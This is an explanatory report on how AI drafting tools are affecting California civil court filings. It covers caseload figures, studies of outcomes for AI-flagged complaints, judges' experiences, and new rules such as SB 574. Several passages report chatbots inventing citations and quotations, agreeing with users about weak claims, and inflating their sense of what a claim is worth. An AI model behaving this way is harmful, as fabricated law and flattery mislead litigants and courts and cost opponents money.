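Part of the rise is a recovery from the pandemic, and the total is only 17% higher than in 2018–19. Limited cases other than evictions account for 63% of the growth since 2021–22, and these cases include most ordinary debt suits. In Southern California, the superior courts of Los Angeles and Orange counties received more civil suits in 2025 than in any year since 2016, according to a study by the legal analytics company Lex Machina, described in Legal Newsline (2026).

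California small claims filings were almost identical in 2023–24 and 2024–25, at half their level before the pandemic. People bring small claims without lawyers, so filings should have risen if chatbots were prompting large numbers of Californians to sue. One possible reason they didn't is that a chatbot saves less work on a small claims form than on a full complaint.

Filings have grown in both Bay Area counties in the Stanford study. The figures for 2023–24 come from the Judicial Council of California (2025), and those for 2024–25 come from its 2026 report.

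| Type of case | Santa Clara, 2023–24 | Santa Clara, 2024–25 | San Francisco, 2023–24 | San Francisco, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 10,365 | 9,909 | 6,644 | 7,173 |
| Limited, except evictions | 10,420 | 14,740 | 4,498 | 6,214 |
| Evictions | 4,053 | 3,984 | 2,781 | 3,436 |
| Small claims | 2,561 | 2,826 | 1,507 | 1,566 |
| All civil cases | 27,399 | 31,459 | 15,430 | 18,389 |

The total rose 15% in Santa Clara and 19% in San Francisco. The two counties' combined total rose 16%, about the same as the statewide total. So heavy AI use among the Bay Area's technology workers has not made court caseloads there grow unusually fast.

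In Santa Clara, all of the growth came from limited cases other than evictions, while unlimited cases and evictions both fell. Debt suits probably explain much of the growth, but perhaps not all. The Debt Collection Lab's count averages about 3,700 debt suits a year in the county from mid-2022 to early 2025. If that count is complete, debt suits would have had to more than double in a year to add 4,320 cases.

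The number of unlimited cases in Santa Clara fell by 4% while AI-assisted drafting was spreading, which is the best local evidence against a flood of new lawsuits. Unlimited cases are the larger disputes, in which plaintiffs often have to draft a full complaint. At least until June 2025, people filing them seem mostly to have used AI for suits that someone would have filed anyway. The figures end before the 2026 complaints behind the Stanford study's headline finding, so a later surge is possible.

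The only direct count of Bay Area cases without lawyers comes from the federal court for the Northern District of California. Self-represented filings there rose to about 841 in fiscal 2025, 22.8% above the previous peak of 685 in 2012. That is a clear increase, but much smaller than the 62.9% in the district that includes Chicago and the 70.0% in Massachusetts.

If new plaintiffs accounted for the entire rise in AI use, self-represented complaints in Santa Clara's superior court would have nearly tripled since 2024. An equivalent count for that court would show whether they have.

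## Case outcomes and judges' accounts: does AI drafting help?

People who sue without a lawyer in federal court still almost never win, and judges dismiss their cases about as often as before ChatGPT. Complaints that look AI-written do somewhat worse than others, though this may be because of the cases themselves rather than the drafting. But some judges find AI-assisted filings easier to understand.

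### Outcomes before and after ChatGPT

Shah and Levy expected easier drafting to bring in weaker cases, because the people who sued as a result would tend to have claims that had not seemed worth the effort before. To test this, they sorted self-represented cases that ended within 180 days of filing into four groups by outcome.

| Outcome within 180 days | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Judge dismissed the case | about 60% | 63% |
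| The sides settled | about 20% | 23% |
| Self-represented side lost | 19% | 13% |
| Self-represented side won | under 1% | under 1% |

The 2026 Stanford study concludes that the quality of the cases has not detectably changed. Georgetown Law sees a possible improvement in the same figures, since losses fell by six percentage points and settlements rose by three. But plaintiffs whose cases are dismissed usually get nothing, just like those who lose. Dismissals and losses together fell from 79% to 76%, an improvement of about three points that a change in the mix of cases could explain.

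The table compares two periods, not plaintiffs who used AI with those who didn't. Many plaintiffs in the later period wrote their complaints without AI, so even a large effect of AI would barely change the overall dismissal rate. If a fifth of plaintiffs used AI and it raised their dismissal rate by 10 percentage points, the overall rate would rise by only two points.

The case counts behind these percentages show more clearly how the additional lawsuits turned out. Cases that ended within 180 days rose from about 2,000 a quarter to more than 4,000 by the second quarter of 2025. Dismissals rose from roughly 1,200 to more than 2,500, and settlements from roughly 390 to more than 900. So about 65% of the roughly 2,000 additional cases ended in dismissal and 25% in settlement. If the newcomers' cases were mostly hopeless, dismissals should account for much more of the increase.

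This also means about 500 more cases a quarter now end in a settlement, even though each plaintiff's odds have hardly changed. About 1,300 more end in a dismissal.

The 180-day limit leaves out slower cases, including nearly all that go to trial. If AI mainly helps people keep a good case going for two years, these figures would not show it.

### How AI-flagged complaints fared

*The New Pro Se* comes closer to comparing AI users with others. It uses writing style to flag complaints as likely AI-assisted, then compares the outcomes of flagged and unflagged complaints that self-represented plaintiffs filed after ChatGPT's release. The figures below cover complaints written without a court form in civil rights and "other statutory" cases.

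| Outcome of finished cases | AI-flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Judge dismissed the case | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Case ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Plaintiff won, among cases with a clear judgment for one side | 6.4% | 8.4% |

The first two rows are based on 406 flagged and 1,911 unflagged cases. The gap in dismissal rates is 7.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 5 points, so it is probably real but could be small.

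The difference in win rates means very little because only 47 flagged cases had a clear judgment. Three of those were wins (6.4%), and one more would have raised the rate to 8.5%, level with the unflagged group.

MLex reports the 6.4% as the share of lawsuits filed using AI that plaintiffs won, which makes winning sound far more common than it is. Plaintiffs won three of the 406 finished cases, or less than 1%, in line with Shah and Levy's figure.

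*The New Pro Se* does not compare settlements. This is a serious gap because settling is the most common way for self-represented plaintiffs to get anything. If flagged complaints led to more settlements as well as more dismissals, AI users as a group might not be worse off.

The flagged complaints cited more law than the others, yet judges dismissed them more often. Cohen-Sasson's first explanation is that AI makes a complaint look better without making the case stronger. To decide whether to dismiss a complaint, a federal judge asks whether the stated facts make the claim plausible, and more citations can't make up for missing facts. Suppose a worker says she lost her job because of her age. A chatbot can cite the right statute, but it will leave out the fact that her replacement was 28 unless she mentions it.

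Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, argue that the usual tests of legal AI miss this problem because they use questions that legal experts have already organized, with the relevant facts included and the irrelevant ones removed. People without lawyers tend to leave out important facts or bury them in a long story. When Lou and Shin altered law exam questions to resemble such accounts, all three models they tested did worse.

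### Weaker claims and newer cases

The gap in dismissals could also exist even if AI had no effect on the quality of anyone's complaint. Suppose four in five AI-flagged cases were as strong as the unflagged ones, and the rest were weak claims, each with a 91% chance of dismissal. The dismissal rate for the flagged group would be 61.1%, which is the reported figure.

Weak claims could end up in the flagged group in two ways. Some people with a case no lawyer would take may have used a chatbot because it was available, but would have sued without it. Others may have sued only because of AI. Cohen-Sasson told Law360 Pulse, in an article carried by MLex, that AI removes two filters that used to stop weak lawsuits. These were the work of writing a complaint and a lawyer's warning that the case was poor, whereas a chatbot tends to agree with its user. If AI leads people to file weak lawsuits they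 would not otherwise have filed, it lowers the average quality of lawsuits, even if it improves the wording of every complaint it helps write.

The larger share of first-time filers among flagged complaints can explain only a little of the gap in dismissals. First-time filers may make more procedural mistakes, and they account for 79.4% of flagged complaints and 70.2% of unflagged ones. But even if judges dismissed their cases 20 percentage points more often than repeat filers' cases, that would account for less than two points of the gap. Poverty is no better an explanation. In the flagged group, 27.3% of plaintiffs had a fee waiver, compared with 24.4% in the unflagged group, a difference that could easily be chance.

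Filing dates may matter more. AI use grew throughout the period, so flagged complaints are newer on average. The comparison includes only finished cases, and the recent lawsuits that have finished are mostly those that ended quickly, often because a judge dismissed them at the start.

For example, suppose half of all cases end within six months and the other half take two years, whether or not AI helped with the drafting. A researcher checks the cases at the end of 2025.

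| | AI-flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Filed in 2023 (all finished) | 40 | 70 |
| Filed in early 2025 (only the early endings finished) | 60 | 30 |
| Finished cases | 70 | 85 |
| Early endings | 50 | 50 |
| Early endings as a share of finished cases | 71% | 59% |

Flagged cases appear to end early far more often than unflagged ones, though the two groups differ only in their filing dates. Cohen-Sasson acknowledges that many recent cases were still pending, and about a quarter of the later complaints were missing from the outcome analysis. Shah and Levy avoid the problem by following every case for the same 180 days. Applying their rule to the flagged and unflagged complaints would show how much of the gap remains.

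The comparison also doesn't adjust for court or case type. Flagged complaints were more than twice as common in the Tenth Circuit as in the Ninth, so differences between courts could explain some of the gap.

Errors in flagging, by contrast, make the gap in dismissal rates look smaller. Judging by how many complaints were flagged before ChatGPT, roughly a third of the flagged ones may be human-written. If those were dismissed as often as the unflagged complaints, the dismissal rate for the AI-assisted ones would be about 65%, and the gap would be 11 points instead of 7.5. Some unflagged complaints surely involved AI too, which would also hide part of any difference.

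### How both papers can be right

Shah and Levy find that outcomes have barely changed, while *The New Pro Se* finds that AI-flagged complaints do worse. The two results are consistent because flagged complaints are a minority, making up 17.5% of the finished cases in Cohen-Sasson's comparison. If judges dismiss them 7.5 percentage points more often, the overall dismissal rate rises by only 1.3 points. The dismissal rate that Shah and Levy measure rose by about three points.

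Neither paper shows how AI affects a particular plaintiff's case. AI might reduce each user's chance of dismissal by, say, five percentage points, while bringing in enough weak cases to raise the group's dismissal rate by more than that. Finding out would require comparing plaintiffs who used a chatbot with similar plaintiffs who brought similar claims without one.

### What judges say

*How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (Kim, 2026) quotes Maritza Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, who says she is seeing "better-drafted pleadings" from people without lawyers. She gets through their AI-drafted motions faster than the ones they write themselves. Some contain errors and invented citations, so she has to be careful, but she generally understands the argument better. She also finds people more confident in court. They used to mumble when she asked why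 they wanted a particular piece of evidence, but now they answer clearly because they have rehearsed with a chatbot.

Her experience is compatible with the flat outcome figures. Federal judges must read self-represented filings generously and look past technical defects, so a plaintiff with a good claim already had some protection against bad writing. Clearer writing saves the judge time, but it changes the result only where the judge would otherwise have missed a valid point. Levy told Kim that drafting is only one part of a lawsuit. A plaintiff also has to gather evidence, meet deadlines and answer the other side's motions.

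Being understood may benefit even a plaintiff who loses. Cohen-Sasson points to research that treats being heard by a court as valuable in its own right.

Judge Allison Goddard, a federal magistrate judge in California, told Kim that people without lawyers often come to settlement talks with a wrong idea from ChatGPT of what their case is worth. One plaintiff who had slipped and fallen in a store wanted $700,000, far more than the claim could justify. Goddard asked whether the number came from ChatGPT, explained the law and suggested a lower amount. "It's like Dr. Google went to law school," she said. Plaintiffs with inflated expectations can refuse fair offers, but the rise in settlements suggests that this has not happened often enough to lower the overall settlement rate.

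Other judges complain about volume. Patrick Schiltz, a federal judge in Minnesota, wrote when dismissing one suit that a litigant cannot "dump hundreds of pages of documents on a court" and expect it to sift through them. TechSpot, summarizing a New York Times report, describes another Minnesota case, in which Donald Sauve sued his ex-wife, her lawyer and a state judge. A court dismissed his handwritten complaint within a month because it lacked jurisdiction, the power to hear the case, which better writing cannot give it. Three months later he returned with a neatly typed complaint, written with help from ChatGPT and Claude, and 50 additional filings.

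The extra filings also cost the other side money. In a federal case in the Central District of California, the law firm Arnold & Porter asked for more than $210,000 for time spent looking up invented citations and responding to what the judge called "bad faith" litigation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*. The plaintiff filed duplicate motions and kept citing fake cases after apologizing for them. His grievance, over the rights to single-character website names, goes back to at least 2008, so AI did not create the dispute.

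Long, repeated filings can also hurt the person who files them. James Tyminski, a lawyer who represents defendants in Ohio, told Law360 Pulse about a plaintiff who filed five or six very long amended complaints, which he believes AI helped write. The court struck most of them and then dismissed the case. Tyminski thinks her claim was good enough that a lawyer would have recovered something for her. He represents the other side, but saying she had a viable claim doesn't help his client.

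All these accounts come from cases in which someone noticed the use of AI. A judge who reads a short, accurate complaint may never suspect that a chatbot helped write it, so judges probably underestimate how often AI produces good work.

### People who say AI worked for them

Some self-represented litigants have won rulings with AI's help. Nan Zhong, the Google manager who sued four universities, partly defeated a motion to dismiss one of his suits. He told Law360 Pulse that AI also finds errors and weak reasoning in the other side's filings. Amr Abouelmagd used ChatGPT to help write his filings in a child custody dispute with his ex-wife, and in December 2025 US Supreme Court Justice Sonia Sotomayor denied an emergency motion against him, according to Bloomberg Law's *Do-It-Yourself Lawsuits Aided by AI Are Clogging US Courts* (2026).

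Both successes are real but limited. When a case survives a motion to dismiss, it can continue, but the court hasn't decided who is right. The Supreme Court routinely denies emergency motions, and Abouelmagd's ex-wife had no lawyer either.

Online accounts are much more favorable than court records. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) examined Reddit posts by people who had used AI for legal problems. Among posts that described a clear result, favorable stories outnumbered unfavorable ones by about 20 to 1. Nobody verified the results, and people who win are more likely to write about it. The reported results do differ plausibly by opponent. They were favorable in 50.0% of disputes where neither side had a lawyer and 25.8% of those where the opponent had one.

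### Good writing and sound arguments

Dan Ho of the Stanford team hopes that AI may improve complaints by people who had no legal help, Focal News reports, and Braswell's experience fits that hope. Ho also worries that AI may use real cases to build plausible arguments that a judge still should not rely on. The outcome figures provide little evidence on that risk.

Suppose a chatbot supports a fired worker's claim with three real decisions, but all three involve employees who had reported their employer to a government agency, and this worker had reported nothing. A database lookup would confirm that the decisions exist. The case may appear in the statistics as just another dismissal if the judge reads the decisions and notices the mismatch, but it looks like a success for AI if the judge misses it.

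Riana Pfefferkorn's caution that AI use implies nothing about a document's quality is also consistent with the dismissal rates. *The New Pro Se* reports that judges dismissed about 61% of flagged complaints and 54% of unflagged ones. A flag therefore barely helps predict whether a complaint will be dismissed, and a judge would learn far more by reading the complaint. Researchers have yet to measure quality directly on a large scale. Shah and Levy plan to do so by examining how well complaints address the relevant statutes and past decisions.

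### Experiments, and the missing Bay Area results

An experiment could separate the effect of drafting from the strength of the case. Lou and Shin describe one from 2022, before ChatGPT, in which laypeople and trained lawyers wrote claims from the same sets of facts. Retired judges who didn't know who had written each claim gave the laypeople's claims lower marks on average, though some laypeople did very well and some lawyers did badly. Adding a third group, laypeople using a chatbot, would show how much of the difference AI removes. Nobody appears to have published such a test for American complaints.

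The closest work in California concerns tenants facing eviction in Los Angeles. In 2023, more than half of them failed to file an answer, and about a third of cases ended in a default judgment, according to Stanford University's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court* (2026). A randomized trial running until the end of 2027 is testing redesigned paper notices, text reminders and free online access to court documents. *Reducing Barriers to Participation in Eviction Court* (Bernal and Caspi, 2026) lists answers filed and default judgments among the trial's main outcomes. The trial is designed to test whether clearer information gets more tenants to respond, but does not test AI drafting. The same Stanford group is also piloting an AI tool that directs people to legal help.

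No published results appear to show how AI-assisted complaints fared in Santa Clara or San Francisco. Stanford HAI's account of the study deals with the text of complaints, and many of the 2026 cases will still be pending. The federal results are a poor substitute, partly because they cover only people without lawyers, while lawyers probably filed most of Santa Clara's AI-assisted complaints.

Researchers could start with the 2024 complaints, since most have had about two years to move through the court. They could compare how often judges sustained a demurrer, California's version of a motion to dismiss, against complaints with high and low detector scores. Limiting the comparison to one kind of dispute at a time and separating lawyers from self-represented plaintiffs would remove some of the differences that make the federal figures hard to interpret.

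## How California courts and lawmakers have responded

California's strictest new rules on AI-drafted filings apply to lawyers. People who sue without a lawyer, whose complaints are the most likely to show signs of AI, are mostly subject to older rules that cover anyone who signs a court paper. Separate rules cover how judges and court staff use AI.

The main measures all came before the Stanford study of November 19, 2026.

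| Date | Measure | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|
| March 18, 2025 | San Mateo County court's policy on AI in filings | Everyone who files there |
| September 1, 2025 | Rule of Court 10.430 takes effect | Court staff, and judges when they are not deciding cases |
| 2025 | *Noland v. Land of the Free* | Lawyers |
| May 14, 2026 | State Bar's updated AI guidance | Lawyers, as advice |
| July 1, 2026 | Santa Clara County court's AI rule takes effect | Everyone who files there |
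| September 30, 2026 | Governor signs Senate Bill 574, effective January 1, 2027 | Lawyers and arbitrators |

It is unclear whether any California court or lawmaker has published a response to the study. By early December, they had only had about two weeks to respond.

### Judges and court staff

The Judicial Council of California, which makes rules for all of the state's courts, adopted Rule 10.430 in July 2025. Its *Amendment to the California Rules of Court* (2025) gave every court until December 15, 2025, to either ban generative AI for its staff and judges or adopt a policy on it. Each policy must keep confidential information out of public AI systems, forbid uses that unlawfully discriminate, and require people to check AI output for errors and bias. A court has to label material it gives the public only if the final version "consists entirely" of AI output, so an AI-drafted notice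 that a clerk has partly rewritten needs no label.

The rule covers court employees, contractors, volunteers and judges. It does not govern what litigants file, so a plaintiff can file a complaint written by ChatGPT without violating it.

A companion guideline, Standard 10.80, applies instead when judges decide cases. Its content is similar, but it is worded as what judges "should" do, and it says only that they should consider disclosing AI use. A June 2026 version of Senate Bill 574 would have gone further by requiring judges to disclose whether anyone who researched or drafted a ruling had relied on AI, according to ComplexDiscovery's *California lawmakers have days to decide whether to put personal citation verification*. A committee removed that requirement in July, and the final law only directs the Judicial Council to revisit the standard in public.

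Sawicki (2026), in *Where Calif. State Courts Landed On Generative AI Use Rules*, found that most of the state's 58 superior courts chose to allow AI in their work. The Santa Barbara Superior Court adopted its *Policy for Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) on the day of the deadline. The policy classifies Grammarly as generative AI, along with ChatGPT and Claude. The Santa Clara and San Francisco courts also had to choose between a ban and a policy.

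### Bay Area rules for people who file

Under the Santa Clara County Superior Court's *Rule 10 Artificial Intelligence*, anyone who files a document, with or without a lawyer, certifies by doing so that it is accurate. People who use generative AI must review the output for invented or incomplete material and take reasonable steps to correct it.

The rule requires disclosure only for "ex parte" material, which one side gives a judge without the usual chance for the other side to respond. Examples include search warrant affidavits and requests for restraining orders. The distinction makes sense because the other side is not there to notice an invented fact. A plaintiff does not have to mention AI in an ordinary complaint, which the defendant can challenge. The Santa Clara County Superior Court's *Local Rules of Court* (2026) date the AI rule to July 1, 2026, so it could not have affected complaints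 from the first half of the year.

San Francisco has no equivalent chapter. None of the 21 main rules in its Superior Court's *Uniform Local Rules of Court* (2026) is devoted to AI, but state law on the accuracy of filings still applies.

San Mateo County, which lies between the two, acted earlier. *New Policy in San Mateo County Superior Court* (Legal Professionals, Inc., 2025) dates the county's notice to March 2025. In its *Court Policy on the Use of Generative AI*, the court tells everyone who files to verify citations independently and warns that failing to do so may bring sanctions. It also advises against typing confidential information into AI tools, which people without lawyers may not realize is risky. The court also proposed a local rule, meant to take effect in January 2026, requiring lawyers and self-represented litigants to know and follow whatever AI expectations it posts on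 its website, where someone suing for the first time would have to know to look.

### *Noland* and the rules for lawyers

In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, the California Court of Appeal fined a lawyer $10,000, twice the penalty in *Mata v. Avianca*, over a brief in which nearly all the quotations were fabricated. According to *California's SB 574*, a commentary by the law firm Shu Firm, the court emphasized that lawyers must personally read and verify what they cite.

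Later rulings elsewhere show how much the penalty for bad citations can vary. ComplexDiscovery describes three from August 2026, all from courts outside the California system:

- The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that had earlier warned about invented citations, found a brief's case citations "systematically defective" and its references to the evidence missing. It treated the due process claims as forfeited but did not punish the lawyer.
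- Arizona's Court of Appeals struck an apparently false quotation and declined to impose sanctions, because it found no other citation problems.
- A federal court in Nevada dismissed a suit accusing a state judge of letting AI decide a case. Judges are immune from such suits, so the court never had to decide whether the accusation was true.

Neither appeals court said AI had caused the errors. The clients in the Fifth Circuit case arguably fared worse than a lawyer who pays a fine, since they lost their citizenship claims partly because of their lawyer's briefing.

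California's State Bar, which regulates lawyers, also updated its advice in May 2026. It advises lawyers to review every AI output before it reaches a court and not to let AI agents file pleadings without meaningful supervision. The bar has proposed adding AI to the official comments on its conduct rules, but the state supreme court would have to adopt those changes.

### Senate Bill 574

Senate Bill 574 turns much of this advice into law. It began in 2025 as a housing bill, and its author, Senator Thomas Umberg, replaced the text with AI provisions in January 2026. The Assembly passed it 75–0 on August 31, the Senate agreed to the changes 39–0 the same day, and the governor signed it on September 30. Bloomberg Law's *California Attorney AI Guardrail Bill Advances to Newsom’s Desk* calls it the first legislation of its kind in the country.

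The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), gives lawyers who use generative AI three duties. They must keep confidential information out of systems that unauthorized people could access, take reasonable steps to check AI output and correct errors, and disclose their use of AI to the court "for all documents submitted to the court". The law does not specify how they must disclose it. Descriptions from spring 2026 also include a duty to remove biased content, but lawmakers deleted that duty in August.

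Under the law, a lawyer also "shall not delegate the practice of law to generative artificial intelligence". *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), from the Governor's office, describes this as a ban on "fully handing over core legal work", such as drafting briefs, though the word "fully" is not in the law. Erin Fraser, a California estates lawyer whose essay ComplexDiscovery summarizes, objects that other rules let lawyers delegate work if they supervise it, and that California courts have never settled what "the practice of law" includes. Because the law also sets duties for lawyers who use AI "to assist" them, it probably allows a lawyer to have a chatbot draft a complaint and then correct it carefully, but probably not to file the draft unread.

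A separate provision forbids court papers containing any citation that the responsible lawyer has not "personally verified", whether or not AI supplied it. The law firm Farella Braun + Martel warned that this prevents lawyers from delegating citation checks to junior staff and could raise the price of legal services. If prices rise, more people may have to sue without a lawyer.

This provision also appears to contain a drafting mistake. California law protects clients from fines when their lawyers make baseless legal arguments, but it identifies the rule against such arguments only by paragraph number. Senate Bill 574 gave that number to the citation rule and moved the rule about legal arguments elsewhere. Read literally, the law now protects clients from fines over unverified citations, while courts could fine them for their lawyers' baseless arguments. ComplexDiscovery pointed out the problem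 before the final vote, but it remains in the signed text.

The law bars arbitrators, who decide disputes privately outside court, from delegating "any part" of a decision to generative AI. They must also tell the parties before relying on AI-generated information from outside the case record. The American Arbitration Association already offers an AI arbitrator for some construction disputes, and a human reviews and authorizes each outcome. The law does not make clear whether that counts as delegating, or what happens to an award if an arbitrator breaks the rule.

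### People without lawyers

Before any of these measures, state law already required a party without a lawyer to sign each court paper and certify its contents, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 574 (Umberg)* explains. By signing, the person certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, they believe the claims have a legal basis, the facts have or are likely to have evidence behind them, and the paper is not meant mainly to harass or delay. These duties apply regardless of who or what wrote the text.

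A judge can penalize a self-represented litigant who breaks these rules, but only enough to deter a repeat. The law normally gives people 21 days to withdraw or correct the filing first, which helps those who did not know a chatbot could invent cases.

The new disclosure duty covers only attorneys, not people without lawyers. The ban on unverified citations refers to "an attorney responsible for submitting the pleading", so the most natural reading excludes them too. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574 (Umberg)* (2026) explains the bill as a response to careless AI use by lawyers and judges. Yet people without lawyers account for 59% of the US entries in Charlotin's database. Lawyers are easier to regulate because they have licenses to lose, and they probably file most of Santa Clara's AI-assisted complaints. Still, the law won't reach people without lawyers,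 who have the highest rate of AI use.

California keeps a list of vexatious litigants, people who repeatedly sue without good reason. A judge can order someone on the list to get permission before filing a new case without a lawyer. In Santa Clara and San Francisco, the person must give the presiding judge a copy of the proposed complaint and explain why it has merit and is not meant to harass. The judge may also require a deposit to protect the defendant.

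This could stop someone who uses a chatbot to produce dozens of hopeless suits. It would do little about ordinary AI-assisted filings, since *The New Pro Se* found that nearly 80% of AI-flagged federal complaints came from first-time filers.

Courts also offer some help. San Francisco has a self-help center in its civil courthouse, and the state publishes guides and fill-in forms. Rule 10.430 allows courts to run their own chatbots that answer questions about court services.

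### Enforcement without a budget

Most of these rules rely on judges to notice violations and act on them. In *Courts ordered to police AI without a budget*, Slomanson (2026) argues that rules meant to promote accuracy could strain courts' limited resources by making judges verify citations more aggressively. Slomanson was writing from a law school, not as a judge, but some judges also describe heavy caseloads.

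Yvonne Campos, a superior court judge in San Diego, called state trial courts "the ERs of the legal profession" at a Stanford conference in April, according to the Daily Journal's *Judges are using AI to manage caseloads* (2026). Her calendar has between one and 130 cases a day. About 15 of her colleagues answered a survey about their AI use. Some used Claude to check child support calculations, and some used Gemini or ChatGPT for legal research because a specialized legal tool took ten minutes to answer. Standard 10.80 counts financial information as confidential, so entering a family's financial details into a public system to check child support could conflict with it.

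Campos also said she had never sanctioned a lawyer, though she could have "a number of times". She feared that the lawyer would retaliate by complaining to the commission that disciplines judges. This is only one judge's account, but if many judges share her reluctance, *Noland* and the new law will deter less than their wording suggests.

The Los Angeles County Superior Court, the country's largest trial court, signed a pilot agreement with Learned Hand, a legal AI company. In June, the Daily Journal's *LA Superior Court judges are testing AI. What does that mean?* (2026) described the pilot as a way to help judges manage a growing caseload. Erica Yew, who retired as a Santa Clara County judge in January, expects invented citations to become less of a problem as AI tools become more specialized. She worries more about fake evidence, which self-represented litigants could not afford to have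 an expert examine.

In *A flood at the courthouse door, part three*, San Francisco litigator Seyedin-Noor (2026) proposes that courts use AI to sort filings, flag duplicates and draft routine orders for judges to correct, but not to decide disputed facts. Seyedin-Noor also wants more money for courts and stronger financial penalties for weak filings. The penalties would discourage careless suits but be hardest on people who cannot risk paying the other side's costs, including some with good claims.

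### Disclosure rules

When filers disclose that they used AI, judges know which papers may need closer checking. *Standing Orders, Local Rules, and Decisions on the Use of AI*, the law firm Ropes & Gray's national tracker of court actions, lists 224 entries that require disclosure, verification or both, and only six that prohibit AI.

A broader duty to disclose AI use makes each disclosure less useful to a judge. Santa Clara received 9,909 unlimited civil cases in 2024–25. If lawyers filed nine-tenths of those and used AI in a third, they would have to make about 3,000 disclosures a year under the new law for those complaints alone. The number could be much higher if a grammar checker counts as generative AI, as it does in Santa Barbara's staff policy. A judge would have no reason to treat most of those complaints differently from others.

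Disclosure can also hurt honest people. In the Texas voting case, prosecutors attacked defense lawyers whose filings had disclosed AI use. A lawyer who stays silent may escape notice. Extending the duty to self-represented litigants would expose people who used a chatbot only to correct their English to similar attacks. Santa Clara's narrower disclosure rule is better balanced because it applies when no opponent is present to catch a mistake.

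### Citation checks at filing

An automatic citation check at filing could catch many nonexistent cases before the other side spends money looking for them. It would not help with complaints that cite no cases, and it would miss false quotations like those in *Noland*.

The check should warn people instead of rejecting their papers. CourtListener had no match for about one in ten citations from briefs written before ChatGPT. If each genuine citation has a 10% chance of having no match, a brief with 20 genuine citations has an 88% chance of at least one false alarm. The rate may be lower for California briefs, but if a clerk wrongly rejects a complaint on the last day to sue, the plaintiff could lose the claim.

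A warning would help self-represented litigants most, because they often lack access to the main legal databases. But San Francisco does not require them to file electronically, so a check built into the e-filing system would miss those who file on paper. A free checker on the court's website and at its self-help center would reach more of them.

### Screening with detectors

Lawyers are allowed to use AI to draft complaints, so screening with a detector targets something the rules mostly don't prohibit. Screening would most plausibly be used to catch lawyers who fail to disclose AI use, and it would work worst when most lawyers follow the disclosure rules.

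Suppose lawyers file 900 complaints, 300 of them AI-assisted, and disclose AI use in 270 of those. That leaves 630 complaints without a disclosure, 30 AI-assisted and 600 not. A detector that catches 80% of AI-assisted text and wrongly flags 5% of human text would flag 24 of these complaints correctly and 30 by mistake, so most of the flagged lawyers would not have used AI. If lawyers had disclosed AI use in all 300, every flag among the remaining complaints would be a mistake.

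People without lawyers would have no duty to disclose AI use, so flagging their filings might only prejudice a judge against them. Courts could still use detectors to estimate how AI use is changing across thousands of filings, if they correct for errors as the Stanford team did and keep scores out of individual case files.

### Better self-help tools

People leave out the facts their claims depend on, a weakness that self-help tools address and better writing cannot fix. A court-run tool could ask a fired worker when she complained and who replaced her, then point out any missing facts before she files. It could also help defendants respond on time.

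These tools carry risks too. People may trust a court's chatbot more than ChatGPT, so a wrong deadline from it could do more harm. A tool that helps only one side could make the court look biased. Easier filing could also add cases to already short-staffed courts.

Even so, self-help tools and citation warnings are the most promising of these options for people without lawyers. Most of the complaints they file in Santa Clara already show signs of AI, so without a court's tool they would often use a commercial chatbot. Before offering a tool widely, courts could test it on one common type of dispute by comparing how many complaints survive a first challenge with and without it.
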